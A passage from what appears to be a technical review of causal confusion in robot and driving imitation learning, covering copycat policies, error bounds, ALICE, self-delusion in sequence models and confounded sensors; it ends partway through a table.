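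Dai and colleagues tested this on a real Franka Panda arm in four tasks, with 10 to 20 demonstrations each and misleading objects in every task. In the cooking task, the robot had to stir vegetables and scoop meat. During the demonstrations, a can of tomatoes always stood near the pan when it held vegetables, and a bottle of sauce when it held meat. In the test, the can and bottle no longer indicated which action was correct. CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than both rival methods across the four tasks. In the other three tasks, the test also moved the target to new positions, so those gains combine resistance to misleading objects with better handling of new positions. The cooking task kept the pan in place, so it tests resistance to misleading objects more directly. In all four tasks, the researchers measured task success, such as whether the gripper touched the button, and not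 damage.

This method relies on the demonstrator to name everything that matters. De Haan and colleagues' search has a similar limitation, because it can only choose among inputs the robot already has. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) shows the effect of a missing input. The robot had to pull objects out of tight clutter, and the demonstrators reacted partly to the forces they felt. Policies given none of these force signals ran out of time significantly more often, and adding force sensing made the robot gentler. Masking the camera images and joint angles could not have supplied the missing force information.

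## Driving policies that repeat their last action, and whether the fault is causal

In de Haan and colleagues' illustration, the brake light misleads the policy because it shows what the driver did a moment earlier. A policy can get the same information without the light, from the car's speed, its recent positions or a few consecutive camera frames. Drivers seldom change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next, so predicting that they will repeat their last action is nearly always correct.

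Suppose a log covers one minute of driving at 10 frames per second, and a pedestrian is in the road for 3 seconds of it. The 600 frames sort as follows:

| Road ahead | Driver's last action | Driver's next action | Frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Drive | Drive | 569 |
| Pedestrian | Drive | Brake | 1 |
| Pedestrian | Brake | Brake | 29 |
| Clear | Brake | Drive | 1 |

A policy that always repeats the last action is wrong in 2 of the 600 frames, so it is 99.7% accurate. But when it controls the car, it never brakes for anyone, and if something makes it brake once, it never drives again. Researchers call a policy that repeats its past actions a copycat, and they call the car's failure to move again after stopping the inertia problem.

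### Better predictions and more collisions

The driving results that de Haan and colleagues cite as a symptom come from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The demonstrator was the navigation system built into the video game GTA-V, which drove 1,000 random routes and produced 2.5 million training frames. The researchers disturbed its driving every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include recoveries from error, then deleted the frames recorded during the disturbances. They tested each policy at eight new locations, with ten drives per location, each lasting about ten minutes of game time.

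De Haan and colleagues compare two policies with the same architecture, one of which also received the car's past trajectory:

| | With past trajectory | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with the past trajectory predicted the demonstrator better but had almost twice as many collisions. It also needed more interventions, in which the game's own driver took over because the car had stopped making progress. Wang and colleagues define collisions and interventions as rates per 100 meters, and distance as the average between interventions. These definitions are hard to reconcile with the numbers, because one intervention every 145 meters would be 0.7 per 100 meters, not 2.94. I would trust the comparison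 between the columns more than the absolute rates, though even that comparison has wide spreads.

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) describe the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In recordings of traffic, a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later, so a policy that receives its own speed can learn to stay stopped. The researchers separated test drives that failed through crashes or timeouts from those in which the car stopped and never moved again. For networks trained from scratch, this last kind of failure became more prominent with more training data.

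### Hiding the past from the policy

The simplest remedy is dropout, which hides the past motion in a random share of the training examples so that the policy can't depend on it. The driving system ChauffeurNet used dropout. De Haan and colleagues found that their own search for the right inputs did significantly better.

Wen and colleagues, who described copycat agents in 2020, removed information about the previous action instead. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe the method as adversarial. In this kind of training, one network compresses the observations, a second is trained to recover the previous action from the compressed version, and the first is trained to make that impossible. Wen and colleagues later tried giving more weight to keyframes, the moments when the expert's action changes. If each of the two keyframes in the one-minute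 log counts 100 times, a copying policy's weighted error rises from 0.3% to 25%, which is too high for copying to look like a good solution.

These remedies can fail when several inputs reveal the past. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests. Its typical velocity error on held-out expert recordings was 0.02 meters per second, yet it completed none of its 60 missions. To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment, an intervention like the shifted table height in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Replacing the last command changed the output by 0.85 meters per second and moved it close to the right command for the other moment. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the output by only 0.01 meters per second, so the policy was barely using either.

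When Lee retrained the policy without the last command, it copied the drone's measured velocity instead. Adding expert labels through DAgger raised success to 21.1% of 180 missions. Lee then collected more such data and tried four remedies: withholding the last command, withholding both the command and the velocity, dropout, and keyframe weighting. Their success rates were between 11.1% and 15.6%. Withholding both inputs stopped the copying, but the policy fitted the expert poorly. Lee trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

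Lee also found that crashes ended 72.2% of the best policy's missions. Adding a separate safety layer, which remembered nearby obstacles and overrode dangerous commands, cut this to 22.2% and raised the success rate to 52.2%. The policy itself was unchanged, so reducing crashes did not require correcting its tendency to repeat its last action.

### The argument that nothing is confounded

Spencer and colleagues accept that policies repeat their past actions, but they consider the problem ordinary covariate shift made worse by feedback, not a causal error. In their example, a car approaching a yellow light brakes once by mistake. Its input now shows that it has just braked. In the recordings, braking was nearly always followed by more braking, so the car continues to brake.

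Their argument against the causal account concerns Z, the previous state and action, which de Haan and colleagues treat as a confounder of the current state s and the expert's action a. Spencer and colleagues reply that Z is fully observed. They cite Pearl's criterion that s and a are unconfounded exactly when

P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s)

They could not find a true confounder in any of the experimental set-ups. Behavior cloning would therefore recover the expert's behavior if it had unlimited data covering every state and a class of policies that included the expert's.

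On this account, the policy fails because real data are finite and real policy classes may not contain the expert, so some error remains. The copying policy in the one-minute log has a low average error, but its errors fall on the frames where the driver reacts to something. When the policy drives, its own actions become part of its later input, so it can repeat its mistakes.

### Error bounds and three levels of difficulty

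Let J(π) be the total cost that a policy π is expected to incur over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert. In this notation, Ross and colleagues' limit for a cloned policy that errs with probability ε per step is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

There are T chances to make a first error, each with probability ε, and an error can spoil up to T later steps. For DAgger the bound is

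J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1, and the total grows in proportion to T instead of T². But when a single action can ruin everything that follows, as in a crash, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Spencer and colleagues note that no method escapes the T² growth when mistakes are impossible to undo.

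They sort imitation problems into three regimes. C is the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does.

| Regime | Policy class contains the expert | Expert covers the learner's states | Bound on extra cost of cloning | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Approaches zero as ε does | More data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so C is finite | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε | A simulator and the old recordings |
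| Hard | No | No | T²ε | Repeated questions to the expert |

In the earlier example of 100 steps and one error per thousand, compounding raised the limit from 0.1 errors to 10. In the Goldilocks regime, with C = 20 and u = 1, the limit for cloning is 2 errors. Spencer and colleagues speculate that many practical problems belong to this regime.

### ALICE, a remedy without further questions to the expert

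For the Goldilocks regime they propose a family of algorithms called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). The simplest version works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record which states it reaches.
2. Estimate, for each state in the expert's recordings, how much more often the policy visits it than the expert did.
3. Multiply the training error on each recorded frame by that ratio.
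4. Retrain on the weighted errors from all rounds so far, and repeat.

In the one-minute log, the expert spent a single frame with a pedestrian ahead and the brake not yet on. A copying policy would spend all 30 pedestrian frames in that state, so ALICE gives the recorded frame a weight of 30. Frames in which the expert was already braking get a weight of zero, because this policy never reaches them. The policy's weighted error is then 30 out of 600, or 5%, compared with 0.3% before, so training now strongly favors a policy that responds to the pedestrian.

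The guarantee is J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error and γ is the error in estimating the ratios. A second version matches the states that follow the policy's actions to those that followed the expert's, and a third combines the two ideas. All versions need an accurate simulator. The second also assumes the policy can recover from any earlier mistake in one step. Spencer and colleagues admit that this is often a very strong requirement.

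They give no test results for ALICE. Plain behavior cloning left no room for improvement on the standard simulated tasks, which they take as evidence that these benchmarks are too easy. Their scores below come from 25 expert runs per task. Within each row, the first three columns of scores use the same reward scale, and higher is better.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with the last action added |
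| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Hopper | 3554 | 3258 | Not listed |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 5496 | 5349 | 4451 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4186 | 3353 | 2919 |

### How much of the causal account survives

The Hopper score is a weaker rebuttal than it looks because it comes from cloning without the previous action, which also did well in de Haan and colleagues' tests. Adding that action hurt performance in those tests, and Spencer and colleagues list no such result for Hopper. On MountainCar, adding it did no harm, which favors Spencer and colleagues' view that better training and enough data remove the problem. On Walker2d and Ant, it lowered the average score by 17% and 13%, but results varied too much between training runs for either drop to be conclusive.

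Wen and colleagues' experiments provide better support. Spencer and colleagues report that a version of Wen's method without the adversary, which amounts to cloning with a better network, often earned about as much reward as DAgger. If changing the network can raise the reward that much, at least part of the original failure was due to the network.

However, observing a confounder allows an analyst to adjust for it but doesn't make the conditional and interventional probabilities equal. The hospital log included the floor's condition, and P(slip | fast) still differed from P(slip | do(fast)). In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the two kinds of probability do match, but only because the policy's inputs include all the expert's reasons for acting.

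They concede that with hidden confounders the causal diagnosis would be correct, and cloning would do badly even with unlimited data. This may describe more real cases than their wording suggests. Wang and colleagues' demonstrator was part of the game and may have used information that the camera didn't show. Lee's expert had privileged information about the forest, while the drone had a camera with a 73-degree field of view. In such cases past motion can stand in for reasons that the policy has no other way to detect. (Spencer and colleagues also object that de Haan and colleagues' method needs an expert on call, but the version that uses test drives doesn't.)

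The causal account also still holds when no recorded frame separates two explanations. Suppose the log had missed the instant when the driver's foot moved, as in the earlier brake-light example. The second row of the one-minute table would then have zero frames. P(a | s) would be undefined for a pedestrian ahead with the brake off, C would be infinite, and ALICE would have no frames to reweight, even if more recordings with the same gap were added.

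This is the hard regime, for which Spencer and colleagues recommend asking the expert questions. De Haan and colleagues recommend the same thing but call it an intervention, so the dispute here is mostly about terminology. The causal version adds a rule for choosing the questions, based on where the candidate policies disagree. It also permits a shortcut, since an engineer who knows that brake lights don't make people brake can remove that input without asking anyone.

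### More demonstrations or a shorter memory

If limited data cause the fault, more data should reduce it. Codevilla and colleagues' cars got stuck more often when trained on more data, but this doesn't clearly rule out limited data as the cause. Extra hours of ordinary driving contain stops and starts in roughly the same proportion as before, so copying the last action predicts the next one just as well.

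*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies robot tasks that can't be done without past observations. In one, a two-armed robot had to search six drawers for a key and remember which ones it had already opened. The paper argues that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations cover only a tiny part of them. Across four tasks on the physical robot, a policy with only the current images succeeded in 14.4% of trials, and adding past images lowered this slightly to 12.8%. Some of the policies with past images made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when the gripper was empty.

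A further simulated experiment tested whether the network was simply failing to extract the right information. The robot had to enter a password on a keypad, and the researchers added an objective that trained the network to output the number of buttons pressed. This improved the count on expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Although the added objective targeted the right quantity, it had strengthened the network's reliance on cues that held only in the demonstrations.

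Big Picture Policies (BPP) is a method that gives the policy fewer past images. About once a second, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks whether a specified event, such as a drawer opening, has occurred. The policy receives the current images and the first frame of each such event. BPP's average success rate was 53.6%, compared with 31.8% for the best earlier method. The trials measured whether the robot finished its task, but they did not score dropped objects or other damage separately.

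When the researchers kept adding demonstrations on a mug-swapping task, the policy with the ordinary history first got worse and then caught up with BPP, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. BPP reached the same level with far less data, but only because people had specified which events mattered. Knowing which events matter is causal knowledge about the task, even though Sobol Mark and colleagues describe the problem as one of coverage.

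### When the mere presence of a history does harm

The clearest recent evidence about what copying policies react to comes from *MOON* (2026), which studied robots following spoken-style route instructions through simulated buildings. *MOON* stopped four existing policies at a chosen moment and continued each from the same position twice, once with the accumulated images and once with only the current image. Clearing the history lowered success from 76.0% to 48.3% when the robot was on its route, but raised it from 13.7% to 28.6% when the robot had just strayed more than 2 meters from the route.

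One would expect the images from the wrong path to be the cause. To test this, the researchers went to 779 moments at least ten steps after the robot had strayed, where success was 13.1% with the full history and 26.3% without it, a gap of 13.2 percentage points. Removing only the images taken since the robot left the route raised success to 16.3%. They then kept the history's length and changed its contents:

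| Contents of the history | Remaining gap to a cleared history, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 13.2 |
| Same images in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| Images from another building | 12.5 |
| Copies of the current image | 8.7 |
| Noise | 7.7 |

So 58% to 66% of the harm remained when the history contained only noise or copies of what the robot could already see. The researchers suggest that the policies had come to treat the presence and length of a history as cues for the behavior that usually goes with them in expert demonstrations. The robots' movements fit this explanation. When a robot had just strayed and its last action was to move forward, an expert would have continued without turning in 1.9% of cases. The policies did so in 48.1% of cases with their history and 10.9% without it.

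These interventions on the policy's input show what its actions depend on, but not which of the two accounts explains why training produced that dependence. They also pose a problem for any remedy that selects one fixed set of inputs, as the mask search does, because the same history that helps while the robot is on its route hurts once it has strayed. *MOON* therefore adds a network to predict when the robot has strayed, and at that moment clears the history and switches to a policy trained for recovery. On the main benchmark this raised success from 63.8% to 69.0%, while clearing the history at random moments with the same recovery policy lowered it to 60.4%. The benchmark scores measure whether the robot reaches its destination and do not account for collisions.

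### Using the expert's gaze

Another source of information about an expert's reasons is where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, define a robust policy with the do-operator. Let S be the factors that should determine the action and T the misleading ones. A policy π with observation o is robust if

P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t)) = P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t′))

for all values s, t and t′. In words, changing the misleading factors from outside must leave the policy's output unchanged. They assume that the expert's gaze has this property, and they train the policy's image network to be most active where the expert looked. Their proof of robustness also requires that the gaze pattern determine everything the network extracts from the image. The authors acknowledge that this won't hold in practice and that people do sometimes look at distractions.

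The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. With the previous action printed on the screen, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the gaze-based method scored on average 27.1% above plain cloning, and OREO, which hides objects at random, scored 11.3% above it. Without the printed action, both scored 13.0% above plain cloning, so gaze helped more when the screen contained a visible distraction. In simulated city driving, the gaze-based method gained about 8% on a score that combines collisions and route completion.

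Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method is not designed for the copycat problem. A printed symbol sits in a part of the screen where the player doesn't look, but a car's speed or recent motion shows up as differences between successive images of the road the driver is watching.

### A driving benchmark with the same past and different goals

Tests on recorded traffic can hide copying because the car's first second of motion is a good predictor of its later path. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept that first second and changed the destination. They generated 9,096 test cases from 3,888 recorded scenes by choosing other destinations the car could plausibly reach if it changed lanes, turned or drove straight on.

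A planner trained by imitation reached its destination in 51.0% of the original scenes and 20.6% of the new set. Much of that drop occurs because the planner picks the most probable of six predicted paths without regard to the goal. When it instead followed whichever path ended nearest the goal, its success rate rose to 30.8%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect harder maneuvers, such as turns where the original driver went straight.

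They then added reinforcement learning, in which the planner also learns by trial and error from a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road:

| Outcome with new destinations | Imitation, path nearest the goal | Imitation plus reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the destination | 30.8% | 49.6% |
| Collided | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Left the road | 8.9% | 26.8% |
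| Got stuck | 44.7% | 1.3% |

The figures from Zhou and colleagues support their claim that the combined method significantly improves adaptability, but not their claim that it significantly improves safety. The share of drives that ended in a collision or off the road doubled, from 24.5% to 49.1%, because many cars that had previously stood still now moved and crashed.

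## Treating a robot's own actions as interventions: the prize-or-frog example

Even Spencer and colleagues accept the causal diagnosis when a demonstrator acts on information that the robot lacks. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down in icy conditions, even when the ice is invisible. A self-driving car trained on their recordings has no forecast. If its input includes its own recent driving, it can infer from its high speed that the road has no ice, because high speed did indicate an ice-free road in the recordings.

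Ortega and colleagues mostly call this error self-delusion. It affects sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, when they also choose actions. Such a model correctly learns from demonstrations that an informed expert's action reveals what the expert knew. The robot's own action doesn't reveal this information, because the robot acts without knowing what the expert knew. But both kinds of action look the same in the model's input.

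### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. Let θ be the number of the prize box, A the box that someone opens, and O its content. The expert knows θ and always opens the box with the prize. The causal graph has the same shape as the hospital corridor's, with θ in place of the floor: θ → A, θ → O and A → O. The recordings contain A and O but not θ.

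A model of these recordings predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, only θ = 1 fits, so P(θ = 1 | A = 1) = 1 and

P(prize | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, because it predicts that the expert would choose each box with probability 1/2. If it then conditions on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, but half of these choices uncover a frog.

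Under do(A = 1), the arrow from θ to A disappears, so θ keeps its original probabilities. Back-door adjustment over θ then gives

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

As with the floor scrubber, reversing an arrow changes the answer. If opening a box determined where the prize went, the same recordings would give P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1.

### A robot arm and two bins

The same problem can occur in a warehouse. In this invented example, a part is in one of two covered bins, left or right. The human operator who recorded the demonstrations had a stock list and reached into the correct bin 90% of the time. The robot has no list, but it has a touch sensor that signals a part on 80% of reaches into the correct bin and 20% of reaches into the wrong one.

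The model of the recordings is a product of three factors:

P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

Conditioning on a reach a and a sensor reading o means dividing this product by its sum over the possible values of θ:

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

If the robot chose the reach, the middle factor is wrong, since P(a | θ) describes the operator. The robot's own rule for choosing, Q(a), doesn't depend on θ. Putting Q(a) in place of P(a | θ) multiplies every term above and below the line by the same number, which cancels:

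P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

The intervention drops P(a | θ) and keeps every other factor, so the robot can still learn about θ from the outcome of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

Suppose the robot reaches into the left bin and the sensor stays silent:

| | Reach as evidence | Reach as intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of left to right at the start | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
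| Factor from the reach | 0.9 : 0.1 | None |
| Factor from the silent sensor | 0.2 : 0.8 | 0.2 : 0.8 |
| Probability that the part is on the left | 69% | 20% |
| Probability of reaching left again | 65% | 26% |

The last row assumes that the operator's choice on each reach depends only on where the part is. A robot that conditions on its own reach will probably return to a bin it has just found empty.

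### Choosing a sequence of actions

For longer tasks, Ortega and colleagues' rule is to draw each action from

P(A_{t+1} | do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})

where a_{1:t} and o_{1:t} are all the actions and observations so far. If θ stays fixed during the task, this equals

Σ_θ P(A_{t+1} | θ, a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}) P(θ | do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})

The first factor is what the expert would do if θ were true. The second is proportional to P(θ) times the probability of each observation so far, with no factor for any past action. The paper also covers hidden facts that change over time.

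Summing over every θ can be impractical, but the robot can get the same distribution of actions by drawing one value of θ from its current probabilities and acting as the expert would for that value. This is Thompson sampling, a long-established method for balancing exploration with the use of existing knowledge. In the warehouse, after the silent left reach, the robot would act as if the part were on the left 20% of the time. Under broad conditions, the policy converges to the expert's. Vuorio and colleagues point out that the robot may not find the hidden fact as fast as possible, because it doesn't choose actions for the information they would provide.

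Ortega and colleagues' experiment is a simulated game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert plays the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They ran the imitator for 20 rounds, three times treating its past actions as evidence and three times treating them as interventions. In the last five rounds of each run, the interventional version played the best arm 14 times out of 15 in total. The version that treated actions as evidence played it 5 times out of 15, all in one run, and had settled on a wrong arm in the other two.

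The robot settles on an arm because playing a wrong arm and losing doubles the odds in that arm's favor against any other arm (0.6/0.1 × 0.25/0.75 = 2). Without the factor for the action, 0.6/0.1, the same loss divides the odds by three.

However, the printed runs are too regular for the stated numbers. An exact imitation of this expert never chooses an arm with more than 60% probability, yet in one conditioning run the agent chooses the same arm 19 times in 20. The simulation probably used a less noisy policy than the paper describes.

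Vuorio and colleagues repeated the game with a network that had a memory and learned by ordinary cloning. They did ten training runs, using episodes of 100 rounds. The network's choices closely followed the formula that conditions on past actions, and it did much worse than the expert when it played by itself. The researchers generated new demonstrations for every training step, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure.

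### Training a network with two kinds of signal

A network trained on recordings doesn't come with a separate P(a | θ) that an engineer could delete. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training so that the network learns the interventional probabilities directly. Applied to the two bins, the procedure is:

1. Hide the part at random and tell the operator, but not the robot, where it is.
2. Have the network predict which bin the operator would choose, and draw the robot's own action from that prediction.
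3. Ask the operator for the right action, penalize the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action, and then discard the answer.
4. Carry out the robot's action and store it in the network's memory.
5. Have the network predict the sensor reading, penalize it in the same way using the actual reading, and store the reading.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the episode ends.

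The penalty in step 3 is the counterfactual teaching signal, because it depends on what the expert would have done in the robot's place. The penalty in step 5 is the factual teaching signal. Training must also block error signals from passing back through the robot's randomly drawn action.

This works because the robot's choices during training carry no information about θ beyond what the robot has observed. The part is on the left in 20% of the training episodes in which the robot reached left first and felt nothing. The operator therefore recommends the left bin in 26% of them, and the network learns that figure as an ordinary frequency. In the operator's own recordings, the part is on the left in 69% of the episodes with the same reach and reading. Ortega and colleagues prove the general result for networks flexible enough to represent the right answer, but don't test the training procedure.

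DAgger collects the same kind of expert labels, but it uses them to correct for distribution shift, which shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues argue that when information is hidden from the learner, the bias from cloning remains no matter how much data or how large a network is used.

### When conditioning and intervening agree

If the robot can observe θ, past actions give it no further information about θ, and P(O | θ, A) = P(O | θ, do(A)). With transparent bins, the robot could copy the operator without any correction. Self-delusion therefore differs from the brake-light confusion, which arose even though the inputs included all the expert's reasons for acting.

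The difference also becomes negligible if the observations soon reveal the task, for example if the camera image shows a label on the correct bin. Ortega and colleagues expect this to be true of many practical domains. That is the main reason to doubt that self-delusion matters much for robots with good sensors.

This problem usually doesn't arise in reinforcement learning and control theory, because engineers keep the controller outside the probabilistic model and specify a separate distribution of outcomes for each action. "Conditioning" on an action then means picking one of these distributions. Since the model contains no P(a | θ), the calculation gives the interventional answer automatically.

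When θ is hidden, the size of the error depends on how much the expert's actions reveal about θ compared with how much the outcomes do. In the five-armed game, Vuorio and colleagues varied both and found that the conditioning policy matched the expert only if the expert was noisier than the game. Consistent demonstrators, whom one would normally prefer, therefore make self-delusion worse. If the expert instead played the best arm only 30% of the time and each other arm 17.5%, a loss on a wrong arm would multiply the odds that it was the best arm by 0.3/0.175 × 1/3 = 0.57, so the imitator would gradually move away from it.

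### Practice with hidden information

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the five-armed game for 2,000 steps with many combinations of expert noise and feedback noise, averaging over 100 trials each. The interventional learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The conditioning learner either matched the expert or failed, and a small change in either kind of noise could switch it between the two. When it failed, it kept repeating its first random choice, which had a one-in-five chance of being right. An engineer who tests a cloned policy at one noise level could therefore miss its failure at another.

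They also compare ordinary cloning with training on histories that the learner itself produced. Let ε be the error per step that remains late in a long episode, and let H, like u in Spencer and colleagues' bounds, be the most reward that one mistake can lose. With interactive training, the learner's average reward per step eventually falls short of the expert's by at most Hε. The corresponding bound for cloning is the sum of the errors at all steps, including those at the start, when the learner cannot yet have discovered the hidden fact.

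The guarantee holds only if the history eventually contains the information the learner needs. It also concerns long-run averages, so mistakes early in an episode don't count. This makes it more useful for playing a slot machine than for driving on an icy road, where the first mistake may be a crash.

The theory covers both DAgger and methods such as GAIL, which need a simulator but no further answers from the expert. Swamy and colleagues tested DAgger on two simulated walking robots that had to run at a target speed known to the expert. One robot received only a signal that it was above or below the target, and the other received the target itself after 200 steps. Giving the policy its last five time steps lowered the reward of ordinary cloning on both robots, but DAgger's reward did not drop sharply.

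Swamy and colleagues note that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to FORWARD, an interactive training algorithm that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. So when an expert is available to answer questions, an engineer can use this existing remedy, and the do-operator explains why it works.

When no such expert is available, Vuorio and colleagues let the robot explore and train a network to infer the hidden fact from how the surroundings respond to the robot's actions. The exploring robot doesn't know the hidden fact, so its actions contain no extra clues about it. The researchers then apply the network to the expert's recordings and train a policy to copy the expert given the inferred fact.

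The tests used a simulated lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, and two walking robots with a hidden target. The method clearly outperformed cloning on all three, equaled DAgger on two and nearly equaled it on the third. GAIL beat cloning only on the lander. The tests measured total reward and did not count crashes or falls separately, and neither the control layout nor the target changed during an episode.

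### Learning from recordings alone

Ortega and colleagues leave open how to avoid self-delusion using only recordings. If the robot reaches left and the recorded operator reached right, the recording doesn't show what the left reach would have produced. Switching to another recording that begins with a left reach doesn't help, since the operator may have reached left because the part was on the left.

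Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can suffice if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, and every action occurs repeatedly in every state. Each recording then shows by itself how its surroundings respond to every action, but real demonstrations don't come close to meeting these conditions.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) makes more practical assumptions but addresses a partly different problem. It includes noise that neither the expert nor the robot observes, and assumes that this noise is added to the expert's action and stops mattering after a known number of steps. On three simulated walking robots with such noise and a hidden target speed, cloning from histories failed to learn a useful policy, and the paper's method did best. However, its target policy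 is the expert's average action given the whole history, including past actions, so the method seems to remove the effect of the noise but not self-delusion.

### Training on the robot's own attempts

A model can also correct some of its predictions by training on its own failures. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player flips 15 switches to open a padlock. The correct settings for ten of the switches stay the same from game to game, and those for the other five change. A small sequence model trained on games played by experts who knew the full code predicted success after its own guesses at those five switches.

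The researchers then trained it further on its own games, labeled with whether the lock had opened. One measure of the error in its predictions of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its rate of finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, this training supplied the factual signal without the counterfactual one. It needs no expert and can stop a robot from assuming that an empty gripper holds a part, but it doesn't by itself show the robot where to look next.

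The closest test on a physical robot is *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026), which trained robot policies with a long memory of past observations and actions. A person watched the robot assemble a toy car and took over whenever it made a mistake, producing 100 recordings that mix the robot's errors with human corrections. The usual approach discards the errors and trains only on the corrections. *RoboTTT* fed the full recordings into the policy's memory but penalized the policy only for failing to predict the corrections. As in counterfactual teaching, the robot's own actions were part of the history, but the policy was not trained to copy them.

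Across two policies with memory, task-completion scores rose by an average of 13% with the usual approach and 33% with the errors included as history. The larger gain came mostly from better recovery after a wrong move. A policy without memory scored 57% whether or not its training included the robot's errors as actions to imitate.

Jiang and colleagues don't present this as a causal correction, and their experiment doesn't isolate self-delusion because it didn't vary what the human knew that the robot didn't. Unlike Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, which discards the expert's answers, the method keeps the human corrections in the policy's memory during training. If the person acts on something the robot can't observe, the policy can still learn to treat those corrections as clues, but in use its memory would contain its own corrections instead.

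## Excluding misleading sensors when a cause is hidden: walking robots in wind and tremors

When a robot lacks information that its demonstrator had, adding a sensor that partly makes up for it can make the robot perform worse. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim trained a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, to cross a maze using recordings of an expert program. The expert knew which way the robot's body was facing. The imitator had a compass instead, and a wind that no sensor measured both pushed the robot and deflected the needle. Imitators that used the compass did well in the wind conditions of the recordings but failed almost completely when those conditions changed.

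### How a compass reading links the expert's action to the wind

In the causal graph, O is the robot's heading, W the compass reading, U the wind, X the expert's action and Y the outcome. The heading influences the expert's action and the compass, and the wind influences the compass and the outcome. These four arrows form a path:

Y ← U → W ← O → X

The compass affects nothing and is a collider on this path, so the path stays blocked unless the policy conditions on the reading. For example, if the needle points east while the robot faces north, the wind must have deflected it, so for any given reading, the heading carries information about the wind. Conditioning on the heading or the wind would block the path again, but the imitator observes neither, so it has to leave the compass out.

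An example in the paper's appendix puts numbers on this. A robot at a junction can take an exposed route, which always works in calm weather and never in wind, or a sheltered route, which works 75% of the time in any weather. Wind blows in 25% of the recorded runs, which makes the two routes equally good on average. The expert can't detect the wind and simply takes the route it is facing, which is the sheltered one in two thirds of runs. The needle indicates that route in calm weather and the other route in wind. In 1,200 recorded runs one would expect:

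| Route the needle indicates | Weather | Expert's route | Runs | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed | Calm | Exposed | 300 | 300 |
| Exposed | Windy | Sheltered | 200 | 150 |
| Sheltered | Calm | Sheltered | 600 | 450 |
| Sheltered | Windy | Exposed | 100 | 0 |

Over all runs, the expert's choice has nothing to do with the wind, since it took the exposed route in a third of calm runs and a third of windy ones. But among the 500 runs in which the needle indicated the exposed route, the expert took that route in exactly the calm ones. The recorded success rate is therefore much better than the rate a robot would get by always taking the exposed route at that reading:

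- P(success | exposed, needle at exposed) = 300/300 = 100%
- P(success | do(exposed), needle at exposed) = 300/500 = 60%

If wind later blows in 75% of runs, the 60% falls to 14%.

An imitator that makes the expert's most frequent choice for each reading will follow the needle, because the expert's route matched it in 60% of the runs with the needle at "exposed" and 86% of those with the needle at "sheltered". Its overall success rate compares with the others as follows:

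| Policy | Wind in 25% of runs | Wind in 75% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
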